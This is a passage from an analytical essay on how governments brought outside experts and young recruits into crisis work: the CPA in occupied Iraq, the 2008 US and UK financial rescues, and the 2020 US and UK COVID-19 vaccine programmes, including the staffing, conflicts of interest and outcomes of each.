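Jay Hallen was 24, two years out of Yale, and bored with his job in real estate. He had taken Arabic classes and was interested in the Middle East. In the summer of 2003 he emailed one of Bremer's advisers to ask about openings in Baghdad. The adviser forwarded his résumé to O'Beirne's office, which called three weeks later. On the day Hallen arrived, Thomas Foley, who was in charge of privatising state companies, asked him to reopen the Baghdad stock exchange. When Hallen said he had no background in finance, Foley told him he could rely on other people.

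Before the war, traders wrote their deals on paper and followed prices on large boards. Hallen wanted a new securities law, an independent regulator, licensed brokers and computerised trading. Bremer approved the law in spring 2004 and appointed nine Iraqis Hallen had chosen to govern the exchange. The new governors bought dry-erase boards and prepared to trade much as before. Their chairman, Talib Tabatabai, told Chandrasekaran that without Hallen, "we would have opened months earlier."

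Hallen had mixed feelings about the war, so he was not an obvious loyalist. His inexperience mattered more, as did the decision to give him the job after he had disclosed it. Even an expert might have struggled. Dobbins and colleagues thought the whole effort was premature, given the state of Iraqi private business.

The CPA's budget office is a more disputed case. The Seattle Times reported that two young recruits "were tapped to manage Iraq's $13 billion budget". The paper said one was the daughter of a prominent neoconservative commentator and had no accounting background, and the other had recently graduated from an evangelical university. Andy McCarthy, a commentator quoted by the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, replied that the first recruit, Simone Ledeen, had an extensive background in accounting and carried out the budget while her superiors managed it.

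McCarthy may well have been right about who was in charge, but the office was weak. David Oliver, a retired admiral who became its first director in June 2003, asked for 31 people. When he left five months later, he had four. His successor, Rodney Bent, came from the White House budget office and told SIGIR that his staff were "completely inexperienced" and that none of them had ever worked on a budget. Bent had no evident reason to attack the administration's recruits, so his account is probably the best evidence that the CPA put people into jobs they did not know how to do.

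Loyalty mattered most clearly in the choice of a health official. Frederick Burkle, a physician with a public health degree, had worked in Kosovo, Somalia and northern Iraq. A week after American forces took Baghdad, a senior official at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) told him that the White House wanted a "loyalist" in his place. The job went to James Haveman, 60, who had run Michigan's community health department under a Republican governor but was little known in international health.

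Haveman put nearly all of the health ministry's $793 million in American reconstruction money into maternity hospitals and community clinics. This left nothing to repair emergency rooms, which were filling with people wounded in insurgent attacks. He also had a team shorten the list of drugs Iraq bought, which he considered a necessary first step toward better distribution. When he left, 26 of the 32 drugs public clinics used for chronic diseases were unavailable.

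SIGIR, however, described Haveman's office as a staffing success. He had assembled a team of 25 before going to Iraq, and his ministry was the first the CPA returned to full Iraqi control. SIGIR's source was an email from Haveman. Both versions could be accurate, since a well-organised team can still choose the wrong priorities.

### Empty posts and short tours

In January 2004 the CPA had 675 vacancies among 1,448 posts. By March it had filled 1,196, but the number of posts had grown to 2,117, so more than two-fifths were still empty. The four regional offices were far worse off, with only 30 of 296 posts filled in September 2003. It took six months to get civilian officials into all 18 provinces. These figures are approximate because the CPA could not keep track of its own people. Smith recalled that "sometimes people simply showed up in Baghdad."

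The people who did come seldom stayed long. The State Department at first asked its staff to serve three months, and raised this to six in January 2004. Recruits under section 3161 signed up for six months, and later for a year, but had no legal obligation to finish. Some senior staff claimed so much overtime that they reached the annual federal pay limit after six to eight months, and then had little financial reason to stay. Only seven people served all fourteen months. SIGIR considered turnover perhaps the most burdensome personnel problem, because people left just as they were learning the job and often had no time to brief a successor.

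The CPA was also short of people who knew the region. In June 2003 Bremer asked the secretary of state, Colin Powell, for about 60 more diplomats, and suggested sending the State Department's entire Arabic school in Tunis to Iraq for six months. The department waited more than two months before asking its embassies for volunteers. Fewer than half of the CPA's staff had ever travelled abroad, according to *Former Washington Post Baghdad Bureau Chief Chronicles Early U.S. Missteps in Iraq*, Saint Mary's College of California's account of Chandrasekaran's remarks. That figure can only be an estimate, and it seems surprisingly low for an organisation with so many soldiers and diplomats.

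As the violence grew, even capable officials found it harder to do much. By the autumn of 2003, staff had to request routine trips outside the Green Zone, the fortified area around the CPA's headquarters, at least a week ahead, and many rarely left. The danger also made recruitment harder. Powell and his deputy found 200 State Department officers willing to go, but Smith said most "quickly got cold feet".

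### Decisions made by experienced people

Senior officials, not young recruits, made the CPA's most criticised decision. On 23 May 2003 Bremer dissolved the Iraqi army and several other security organisations. SIGIR estimated that this put some 500,000 men out of work, many without compensation. Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Clinton, drafted the order in consultation with Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's office. Rumsfeld approved it on 19 May, and Bremer told President Bush and the National Security Council about it on 22 May. Powell said he had known nothing about it until then. The Pentagon had not yet set up its recruiting team when the order was issued.

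Slocombe argued that the order merely recognised that the army had already disintegrated. Some American commanders disagreed, saying that they had begun to re-form some units and that the soldiers had gone home to await instructions. David Petraeus, then the general in charge of Mosul, believed the order had created at least "tens of thousands" of additional enemies. The CPA had kept the police, but Dobbins and colleagues thought the critical failure was the slow rebuilding of both the police and the army.

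The effort to advise Iraq's police had a well-known outsider in charge but very few staff. A Justice Department team concluded in May 2003 that Iraq needed more than 6,600 foreign police advisers. The White House sent Bernard Kerik, who had been New York's police commissioner on September 11. He held two staff meetings, went on night raids and left after three months. He later said he had not been given enough money to hire advisers or set up large-scale training. In December the CPA's team for the whole interior ministry, which oversaw the police, still had barely two dozen people.

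### The case for the CPA's staff

Bremer and his colleagues blamed Washington for sending too few people. Bremer had repeatedly asked Rumsfeld for more, and later said the shortage lasted "right to the end". His complaint has some support. In July 2003 the American military headquarters in Iraq, which did not recruit through O'Beirne's office, had filled only 37% of its own posts. Loyalty tests therefore cannot have been the main reason for the shortage, though they could have made it worse by discouraging or excluding willing people. The United States Institute of Peace interviewed 113 people who had served in Iraq and concluded that civilian agencies could not quickly mobilise large numbers of the right people.

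Former recruiters told SIGIR that they had hired outstanding people with the proper skills, but officials who had worked with the recruits often disagreed. Patrick Kennedy, Bremer's chief of staff, remembered the young political recruits as generally hard-working and eager to learn. After Ryan Crocker, an experienced diplomat who spoke Arabic, left in July 2003, Bremer relied heavily for political advice on three less senior aides, Scott Carpenter, Meghan O'Sullivan and Roman Martinez. They had worked on democracy programmes or Middle East policy in Washington, and Dobbins and colleagues called all three "competent and energetic", but none spoke Arabic. They gained influence partly by staying while more senior experts came and went.

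Dobbins and colleagues concluded that Bremer's team "performed credibly" given its circumstances, and noted that the Iraqi economy grew by 46.5% in 2004. Much of that growth must have been recovery from the wartime collapse. Their history also relies heavily on the recollections of the people they judge. But they argue persuasively that better junior staff could not have made up for the lack of a plan, money and security.

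The Treasury Department's team showed that better staffing was possible, at least on a small scale. Its financial experts reached Baghdad in April 2003, and by early June more than 1.5 million Iraqi workers and pensioners were getting regular payments. The team then helped the central bank replace the currency through 243 banks, although insurgents attacked 15 of the convoys carrying the new notes. Ali Allawi, an Iraqi minister at the time, contrasted the professionalism of the Treasury and USAID with the "rank amateurism and swaggering arrogance" of too many CPA recruits.

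The emergency let the Pentagon's recruiters hire people without a competition, but they had no other reliable way to find out who could do the work. They had to fill jobs in dozens of fields, sometimes from requests that did not specify the tasks or the level of experience. The Treasury, by contrast, could judge whether a candidate understood banking. Rabi and Lawrence likewise recruited young physicists they knew and whose work they understood during the Second World War.

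## Whom did governments bring in during the 2008 financial crisis?

Five years after staffing its part of the occupation of Iraq fairly well, the US Treasury had to recruit financial experts at home on a much larger scale. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and banks almost stopped lending to one another. The government soon needed people who could invest in hundreds of banks and restructure two car companies. It found most of them among its own officials and in finance. A few people in their thirties gained considerable influence, but the officials with the most authority had all been in senior posts for at least two years.

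### The people already in charge

Henry Paulson, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had been Treasury secretary since July 2006. Ben Bernanke, previously an economics professor at Princeton, had chaired the Federal Reserve, the central bank, since February 2006 and had earlier served on its board. Timothy Geithner had run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York since 2003, after a long career at the Treasury. The crisis made all three jobs much more powerful, but it led to a promotion only for Geithner, who succeeded Paulson in January 2009, at 47.

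Bernanke happened to be an expert on the Great Depression. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had blamed its severity on the Federal Reserve, for letting the money supply shrink by about a third. In a 1983 article, *Nonmonetary Effects of the Financial Crisis in the Propagation of the Great Depression*, Bernanke argued that bank failures had also done damage apart from their effect on the money supply. When a bank fails, its knowledge of which borrowers are reliable is lost. The remaining lenders cannot easily tell a sound business from a bad one, so they prefer to hold cash and government bonds, and low interest rates do not help the firms they turn away.

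Bernanke's argument implies that a central bank should replace the missing lenders as well as cut interest rates, and two Federal Reserve programmes closely fit it. In October 2008 the Fed announced that it would buy commercial paper, the short-term debt companies use to pay for inventory and immediate bills. In November it said it would lend up to $200 billion to holders of new securities backed by consumer loans, such as car and student loans. The Treasury promised $20 billion of protection against losses, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008).

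Bernanke's research probably made him act faster and more boldly, but it is hard to say by how much, since other central banks also lent on a huge scale. Lehman still failed. Bernanke said the Federal Reserve had no legal power to rescue the firm, but the economist Laurence Ball has disputed this.

### The plan behind the glass

The Treasury began preparing for a general collapse after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly failed in March 2008. Phillip Swagel, then the department's chief economist, and Neel Kashkari, an aide to Paulson, wrote a memo on what to do if the banks ran short of capital. Swagel (2009) recalled that it went through more than a dozen versions that March and April. Paulson took both men to show the plan to Bernanke in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, which is named after the plan.

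The memo had four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Outside economists expected American financial institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and Swagel and Kashkari proposed a $500 billion fund.

Buying new shares in a bank raises its capital, but buying its assets at their market price does not. Suppose a bank has assets worth $100 and debts of $92, which leaves $8 of capital to absorb losses. Its mortgages then lose $6 in value, leaving $2 of capital. If the government buys the mortgages at their new price, the bank has cash instead of mortgages but still only $2 of capital. The government would have to overpay for the mortgages to restore the bank's capital. If it buys $6 of new shares instead, the bank's capital returns to $8, and taxpayers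 own part of the bank.

Every option needed an act of Congress, and Swagel thought Congress would not pass one unless Paulson and Bernanke first announced that the financial system was close to collapse, by which time it might be too late. They made more or less that announcement in September. Congress passed the rescue law on 3 October, four days after the House rejected an earlier version.

The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion. Paulson had presented it mainly as a way to buy mortgage assets, but within two weeks the Treasury decided to spend $250 billion on bank shares instead. It could switch quickly because Congress had let it buy almost any financial instrument and its staff had already considered buying shares. By 25 November the Treasury had put more than $150 billion into 52 institutions. The Treasury never used the full $700 billion, and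 Congress lowered the limit to $475 billion in 2010, according to GAO's *Treasury Continues to Implement Its Oversight System* (2012).

In October 2007, Ted Gayer, an economist at the Treasury on a year's leave from Georgetown University, and his colleague John Worth proposed that the government pay part of the cost when lenders cut struggling homeowners' interest rates. The Bush White House did not want to be seen rescuing irresponsible borrowers, but according to Swagel, the Obama administration adopted the idea in 2009.

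### Kashkari's office

The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* set up an Office of Financial Stability inside the Treasury to run TARP. A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary was to lead the office, but Paulson could name an interim head himself. The act also gave him direct-hire authority for the staff and let him waive contracting rules in urgent cases and appoint banks as the government's agents. It created oversight posts too, including a special inspector general and the members of a congressional panel. A separate oversight board added no newcomers, since its members were Paulson, Bernanke and the heads of three other agencies.

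Three days after the law passed, Paulson chose Kashkari, who was 35. Kashkari was a former Goldman Sachs banker (AP, 2008) who had started as an engineer, working on technology for space telescopes, and had then advised computer security companies on mergers. He followed Paulson to Washington in July 2006 as a senior adviser and worked on energy policy and relations with India before taking on the housing crisis, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Kashkari Appointed Interim Assistant Secretary for Financial Stability*. He had already had a Senate confirmation hearing in June for a different assistant secretary post, where the chairman of the banking committee stumbled over his name (The Washington Times, 2008).

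By 2008, Kashkari was therefore no longer the outsider he had been in 2006. Paulson had brought him in, and the crisis made his fairly senior job one of the most visible in Washington. His knowledge of the plan must have helped, since nobody had time to learn the subject from scratch. He later became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

His first deputies also had experience in public finance. The Treasury looked for government employees who could start at once, and the five interim chiefs came from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the Export-Import Bank and the International Monetary Fund. By 21 November about 48 people were working on TARP, many of them on loan. The chiefs had identified about 130 positions, but only five permanent ones had been filled. In January 2009 Kashkari put the staff at 90, according to the Capital Research Center's *How to Spend $178 Billion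 in 86 Days*, a critical account of one of his talks.

GAO worried that the Treasury was handing out money before writing procedures to check how banks used it, and that key people would leave with the Bush administration. The Center for Public Integrity, citing a later GAO review, reported that staffing remained difficult even after the office had grown to 200 employees, because more than half of them, including some key managers, held temporary appointments.

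### Expertise with interests attached

The Treasury hired contractors even faster than staff. On 6 October it advertised for a bank to hold the assets it bought and keep records of them. Seventy firms had replied by 8 October, and on 14 October the Treasury chose Bank of New York Mellon, which was also among the first eight banks to receive TARP money.

GAO found that six of the first eight contractors and agents had reported actual or possible conflicts of interest. Five had clients that were receiving or might receive TARP money. The firms' employees were not subject to the conflict-of-interest laws that apply to federal staff, and the Treasury relied on the firms to report problems. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (March 2009) still urged the Treasury to do more to identify and limit these conflicts.

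The special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, was a federal prosecutor from New York in his late thirties. In 2009 he objected to a programme in which private fund managers would buy mortgage securities partly with government money, because a manager who already held the same securities for other clients could use public money to push up their price. Barofsky wanted the managers to use separate staff for the government's funds and their other funds. The Treasury refused, arguing that this would cut the government's funds off from the firms' best people, and used other restrictions instead.

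The Treasury had a point, since it was paying for that expertise. But Barofsky noted that the Federal Reserve had imposed similar barriers on managers it hired, so requiring them did not necessarily mean giving up the expertise. Governments face the same difficulty in getting both expertise and honesty whenever most of the people who understand a crisis work for the companies involved in it.

### Financiers in the car business

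When President Obama took office in January 2009, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were nearly out of money. President Bush had lent them $17.4 billion from TARP in December and set a 31 March deadline for plans to make them viable. Geithner and Lawrence Summers, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, decided the problem needed its own team.

Summers and Geithner chose Steven Rattner, a 56-year-old investor, to lead the auto task force. Rattner had no experience of government or carmaking and barely knew one car from another, as he admitted in *Why We Had to Bail Out GM and Chrysler* (Rattner, 2009). Summers had known him for 15 years, and both men thought his 26 years in finance mattered more. They were probably right, because the immediate task was to reduce the companies' debts and costs, not to design better cars. But some Michigan legislators from Rattner's own party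 disagreed. The New York attorney general was also investigating his former firm's dealings with a state pension fund.

Rattner brought in Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had spent the previous 12 years working on behalf of steelworkers. Bloom made up for Rattner's lack of experience with unions and gave the team some political protection on the left. Rattner also hired Harry Wilson, a financier and registered Republican who had sent an unsolicited résumé with a long covering letter. Wilson then emailed his own contacts and drew hundreds more résumés. The team finished hiring within a couple of weeks, which would have taken much longer on Wall Street. Like the physicists of 1940, its members relied heavily on personal networks, but they could also judge a stranger's qualifications.

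They had about five weeks to learn the industry and recommend a plan. Their most useful idea was to use Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a new company buy the good assets of a bankrupt one and start operating immediately. Chrysler and GM each came out of bankruptcy in about six weeks, while Delphi, a large parts manufacturer, had been in ordinary bankruptcy for more than three years.

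In a 2010 audit, the special inspector general found that Rattner's team had criticised GM's original timetable for closing car dealerships as too slow, and that GM had then accelerated it. The inspector general faulted the team for giving too little thought to the jobs this would destroy in the middle of a recession. But Rattner had said in the Brookings Institution's *On the Road Again?* (2009) that the companies, not the government, had decided which dealerships to close.

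### Brian Deese and the Chrysler decision

The team's best-known young member, Brian Deese, was 31 and had not finished his law degree at Yale. He had worked on foreign aid at a Washington research centre and as an assistant to Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to President Clinton. In 2008 he worked on economic policy for Hillary Clinton's campaign and then for Obama's. From the election until mid-February he was the only person working full-time on the car companies. The Yale Daily News reported that he told the New York Times this was "a little scary".

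The hardest decision was whether to save Chrysler. Austan Goolsbee, one of Obama's economists, argued for letting it close. He said most of its customers would probably turn to GM or Ford, which would then hire more workers and be more likely to survive. Sperling argued for saving it to protect the industrial Midwest. At one point the advisers split four to four. Rattner suspected that Goolsbee was right in theory but feared the immediate loss of some 300,000 jobs in such a deep recession.

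Deese supported a deal in which the Italian carmaker Fiat would take over much of Chrysler. He argued that letting Chrysler close would also cost the government money, through unemployment insurance, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and the bankruptcy of towns that depended on its factories. By his argument, the government had to compare the cost of a rescue with the cost of a closure.

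The Treasury eventually lost about $2.93 billion on its $10.47 billion investment in Chrysler, according to Nye (2020). That is just under $10,000 for each of the 300,000 jobs at risk. If Goolsbee was right that two-thirds of those jobs would have reappeared at other companies, the loss was about $29,000 for each job saved. Deese's argument therefore depended a good deal on how many people would have stayed unemployed, and for how long. He also could not have known in March 2009 that the loss would be so small.

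Deese's memo does not seem to have settled the matter, although The New York Times wrote that it "ended the debate", in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Who Is Brian Deese?*. Rattner described Obama as torn when the advisers met him on 26 March, and The Detroit News (2009) reported that Goolsbee still led the opponents. Obama decided to offer Chrysler more money if it could reach an agreement with Fiat. The job losses and the cost of liquidation largely convinced him, so Deese's analysis clearly helped.

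Deese was a junior aide, but his work could reach the president partly because so few people stood between them. He sat just outside the office of Summers, who reported to Obama. Deese had also studied the companies for three months before most of his colleagues arrived, and Rattner relied on his understanding of how the White House made decisions. He still needed Rattner and Bloom to support his conclusions. Summers, who was known for his impatience with weak analysis, praised Deese's grasp of both the economics and the politics. Twelve years later, Deese held the job Summers had held during the crisis.

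### Elizabeth Warren's agency

Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who studied bankruptcy, proposed a new agency before the crisis and then helped build it. In a 2007 article, *Unsafe at Any Rate*, she pointed out that the government kept dangerous toasters off the market but did little about dangerous mortgages. She wanted a commission to regulate loans and credit cards the way an existing commission regulated household products.

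In November 2008 the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, appointed Elizabeth Warren to the congressional panel overseeing the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and she became the panel's chair. The panel could hold hearings and publish reports, but it could not give the Treasury orders or force witnesses to appear. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. Findings like this made Warren well known.

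Warren's influence on the programme was more limited. She publicly supported a plan for the government to cover half of a lender's losses if it eased the terms of a mortgage and the borrower still defaulted. Treasury economists objected that lenders would get public money only when the easier terms failed to prevent a default. Swagel, who opposed the plan, wrote that Warren privately agreed that banks would benefit more than homeowners. He thought she supported it because there seemed to be no other proposal to prevent foreclosures.

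Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010 as part of a wider reform of financial regulation. That September Obama made Warren, then 61, a White House assistant and special adviser to the Treasury secretary, to set up the bureau. Neither post needed Senate confirmation. She spent almost a year hiring staff and organising the bureau, which gave her much more authority than she'd had on the panel. But Republican senators opposed her as its permanent director, and in July 2011 Obama nominated Richard Cordray, whom she had recruited to run enforcement. An academic with a clear proposal and political allies could follow this route, but it took Warren four years, and she was already eminent when she started.

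### Bankers in the British Treasury

The British Treasury was even less prepared. It had three people working on financial stability when the crisis began and later increased that to 30, according to Mortgage Solutions (2012), a trade publication. A senior official said, "We should have had five teams and 100 people."

Ministers brought in bankers to fill part of the gap. In early October 2008 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, made Paul Myners, a 60-year-old former fund manager, minister for financial services, with a seat in the House of Lords. Within days the government announced it would invest in the banks. Shriti Vadera, a former UBS banker who had advised Brown for years and was already a minister, helped design the plan. Robin Budenberg, who was still at UBS, advised on it and later ran the company that managed the government's bank shares. John Kingman, a Treasury official, was that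 company's first chief executive.

Sharon White, a senior civil servant, later reviewed how the Treasury had managed the crisis. She recommended that it plan better for emergencies and develop "deeper expertise" among its own staff (Civil Service World, *Staff key to Treasury crisis response*, 2012).

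## Why did outsiders lead the COVID-19 vaccine programmes?

On 15 May 2020 President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, with Moncef Slaoui, a 60-year-old former drug company executive, as its chief adviser. On the same day the head of Britain's civil service sent Kate Bingham, a 54-year-old biotechnology investor, her letter of appointment as chair of the UK Vaccine Taskforce. Neither had held a government job before, but both had spent about thirty years developing new medicines or financing companies that did.

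Few officials in either country had taken a vaccine from the laboratory through trials and into mass production. The shortage of such experience was worse in Britain. In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, submitted to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Bingham (2025) recalled that the civil servants who first worked on vaccines knew little about the drug industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies.

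### Two leaders for Operation Warp Speed

The American plan came from inside the government. In April 2020 two doctors, Peter Marks and Robert Kadlec, proposed developing several vaccines at once and manufacturing them before the trials had finished. Marks was the career official in charge of vaccine regulation at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kadlec was a political appointee who ran emergency preparedness at the health department after a long career in the Air Force. Marks named the programme Operation Warp Speed, but he soon went back to the FDA, which would have to decide whether the vaccines were safe and effective.

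Slaoui, an immunologist who had run the vaccine business at the British company GSK, took charge of the science. General Gustave Perna, who led the Army's supply and maintenance command, became chief operating officer and oversaw production and delivery. The health and defence departments ran the programme jointly, and a board under their two secretaries made the main decisions.

Slaoui worked for a consulting firm that already had a contract with the health department, and he took a fee of $1. Like ARPA's first technical staff after Sputnik, he was a contractor, so he could not commit public money or give orders to officials. Perna could do both but had no experience of vaccines, so the two men depended on each other.

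GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) shows that much of the work was logistics. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of vaccine factories. Officials used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give vaccine makers priority over other customers on 18 supply contracts. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who were needed to install equipment. The Defense Department lent 16 people to do quality control at two plants until the owners could hire their own staff.

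The programme still missed its first target of vaccinating 20 million Americans by the end of 2020. Only about 3 million had received a dose by then. In December, Perna apologised to state governors for promising them more vaccine than they got. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March.

### Bingham's six months

Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, set up the Vaccine Taskforce in March 2020 with a small team from the business department and a board of outside experts. An expert who joined that spring told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the taskforce had risked "becoming a talking shop". Kate Bingham joined the board in April. A civil servant had put her on the list of possible members, and Vallance, who had known her since 2006, approved.

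On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on Boris Johnson's behalf to chair a new version of the taskforce, led by people from industry. She accepted the next day, on condition that she would report directly to the prime minister, serve for only six months, have a dedicated budget and approve all public statements in advance. The job was unpaid. Johnson told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it", and she replied that her task was to find one that worked, wherever it came from.

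Bingham had little contact with Johnson after that, apart from occasional text messages, and spoke most weeks to the business secretary, Alok Sharma. Her direct line to Johnson probably helped mainly because the rest of the government knew she had it. She had little formal power. Her experts chose a vaccine and outlined a deal, and then civil servants negotiated the contract and wrote a business case, often more than 100 pages long. Four ministers made the final decision, sometimes at short notice. She thought this worked well, although the standard form for a business case had no section on science.

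Kate Bingham, who chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, recruited the industry specialists, while Nick Elliott, a former soldier from defence procurement, assembled the officials. Her deputy was Clive Dix, a drug developer she had already backed as chief executive of two companies, who offered her his help on 6 May. Ian McCubbin, who had spent his career manufacturing medicines, took charge of production. Maddy McTernan, from the body that manages the government's shareholdings, negotiated the contracts. Ruth Todd, who had worked with Elliott at the Ministry of Defence, ran the project and had officials rehearse deliveries with pizza boxes the size of Pfizer's vaccine containers. By December more than 150 people were working for the taskforce, which the government later used as a model for its AI taskforce.

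When Bingham arrived, officials had already hired a management consultancy to survey the world's vaccines and recommend some. The firm had no particular knowledge of vaccines, so she gave the job to Dix's team. Bingham could tell whether people were any good, at least in her own field, whereas the officials, much like the recruiters for occupied Iraq, could only hire them quickly.

### Buying vaccines before the results

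About 190 vaccines were in development in May 2020, and no one had produced a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus. The taskforce's experts told Bingham that a vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of working, and that one at an earlier stage had a 10% chance or less. She therefore spread the risk, as she had done as an investor.

If seven vaccines each have a 15% chance of working and their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 68%. At 10% each, it is about 52%. But the results were not really independent, because most of the vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the surface of the virus. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably have failed together. Bingham and Dix reduced this risk a little by choosing vaccines of four types, from traditional ones made with whole virus to new ones made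 with messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body to make the protein. They first thought they would need up to twelve vaccines and settled on seven. Operation Warp Speed followed the same principle and backed six, two of each of three types.

The next decision was to manufacture at risk, which means paying for large-scale production before trials show that a vaccine works. Companies normally wait, because most vaccines fail. Starting earlier can save many months, but the money is lost if the vaccine does not work. Governments could afford that risk much more easily than companies. In June 2020 the taskforce estimated that it would need about £5 billion by the end of 2022, and its civil servants put the economic benefit of success at between £10 billion and £200 billion. To break even, the plan needed a 50% chance of success at the lower figure and 2.5% at the higher one.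 Bingham considered the whole calculation speculative, and the width of the range tends to support her view. But the plan looked worthwhile across most of that range, even without counting the lives it might save.

Both governments also ordered doses in advance. The table lists the first large American order for each vaccine and the British agreements as of December 2020.

| Vaccine | United States | Britain |
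|---|---|---|
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | 300 million doses, up to $1.2 billion (May) | 100 million doses (August) |
| Novavax | 100 million, $1.6 billion (July) | 60 million (autumn) |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 100 million, $1.95 billion (July) | 40 million (October) |
| Sanofi/GSK | 100 million, up to $2.1 billion (July) | 60 million (provisional) |
| Janssen | 100 million, about $1 billion (August) | 30 million (provisional) |
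| Moderna | 100 million, about $1.5 billion (August) | 7 million (November) |
| Valneva | None | 60 million (September) |

The United States spent more than $10 billion on the six vaccines, including earlier research grants, according to HSToday. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) put the expected cost of Britain's signed contracts at £2.9 billion for 267 million doses, or about £11 a dose. Provisional agreements raised the total to 357 million doses. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) recorded that Britain later set aside £8.3 billion for the vaccination programme up to March 2022, with £4.6 billion for the taskforce and £3.7 billion for giving people the vaccines.

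The contract terms varied. The United States promised to pay Pfizer only for doses that the FDA had authorised and the company had delivered, so Pfizer carried most of the risk. AstraZeneca agreed to forgo profit, but Britain had to cover the company's costs even if the vaccine failed.

Bingham's connections helped most with Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech. Her first call was to a BioNTech executive whose previous company she had invested in. Both firms answered her team's questions candidly, and in July 2020 Britain became the first country to agree outline terms with them. That month the companies warned her that the Trump administration planned to use the Defense Production Act to claim all the available vaccine. To secure its place in the queue, Britain would have to promise within 24 hours to protect them against legal claims. Elliott and McTernan met the deadline because officials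 had spent the previous weeks working out how much the promise might cost.

She was more cautious about Moderna, which wanted several hundred million dollars in the summer. The company would not give detailed answers about its Swiss factory, and Dix thought Britain would receive little before the middle of 2021. Britain bought only 7 million doses in 2020. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* dates the first British use of Moderna's vaccine to April 2021, four months after Pfizer's, so Dix's forecast was fairly good.

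### How much credit do the leaders deserve?

Much had happened before either of them was appointed. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Oxford University's scientists took just over two weeks. The British government agreed in March to pay for Oxford's first trials. Oxford signed its outline deal with AstraZeneca in April, after John Bell, an Oxford professor who advised the government, had introduced them. In the United States, a health department agency had awarded hundreds of millions of dollars to Janssen and Moderna by mid-April. The government announced its AstraZeneca order six days after Slaoui's appointment, so officials must have negotiated most of it without him.

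Pfizer took no American research money and would probably have produced its vaccine without Operation Warp Speed, though perhaps not on the same scale.

The experts' odds were also much too pessimistic. British regulators eventually approved all seven vaccines in Bingham's portfolio. Picking a vaccine that worked was therefore easier than expected, and it was harder to pick companies that could deliver early. Sanofi and GSK, which had far more experience of vaccines than Moderna, did not get approval until late 2022. The taskforce judged Pfizer and Moderna well, but it was too hopeful about AstraZeneca at first. The April deal was for 30 million doses by September 2020, but by June it was clear that production would fall far short.

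In April 2026, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her report on vaccines. Her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* called the taskforce's work excellent but also credited decades of mRNA research, Britain's scientific and clinical institutions, the willingness to spend money at risk, and a flexible regulator. One study she cited estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. The *Boardman Review of Government COVID-19 Procurement*, which the lawyer Nigel Boardman carried out for the government, attributed the vaccine programme's success partly to "scaling up existing solutions", which it said reduces risk.

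The best evidence that the vaccine programme's leaders made a difference is a comparison with Britain's search for drugs to treat the disease, which drew on much of the same science and the same health service. In closing submissions to the inquiry, lawyers argued that the drugs programme had been slower and more bureaucratic and had achieved less, and that people whose immune systems could not respond to vaccines had suffered as a result. The lawyers were advocates, and the drugs programme had one great success, the cheap steroid dexamethasone. The drugs programme also had lower priority and less independence, so leadership was not the only reason for the difference.

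Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, six days before the United States and nearly three weeks before most of the European Union, partly because the British regulator approved Pfizer's vaccine first. Slaoui and Bingham probably deserve credit for getting vaccines to people weeks or months sooner, when thousands were dying every week, rather than for the existence of the vaccines.

### Conflicts of interest

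Slaoui's contract kept him outside the conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees, which immediately caused trouble. He had been on Moderna's board until he took the job, and he held stock options in the company worth about $12 million. He also owned roughly $10 million of GSK shares. Elizabeth Warren, by then a senator, called on him to sell. Slaoui sold the Moderna options and promised to give the gains made since his appointment to cancer research. He kept the GSK shares, saying that they were his retirement savings and that he would not have taken the job if he had been required to sell them. That July, GSK and Sanofi won the largest of the six orders.

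Nothing suggests that Slaoui steered the money to Sanofi and GSK. They were obvious candidates for funding, and their vaccine arrived too late to make much difference. But the public had to rely largely on trust, because as a contractor he did not have to disclose his finances as a senior official would.

Britain dealt with conflicts of interest more thoroughly, and in only ten days. Officials examined all of Bingham's business interests before confirming her appointment, and she left two boards and committees. Her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was in office. It also stopped one listed fund from buying or selling any vaccine shares until a year after she left, which may have cost that fund's investors money. Her case was easier than Slaoui's because her firm did not specialise in preventive vaccines. Still, that speed weakens the argument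 that an emergency leaves no time to check for conflicts.

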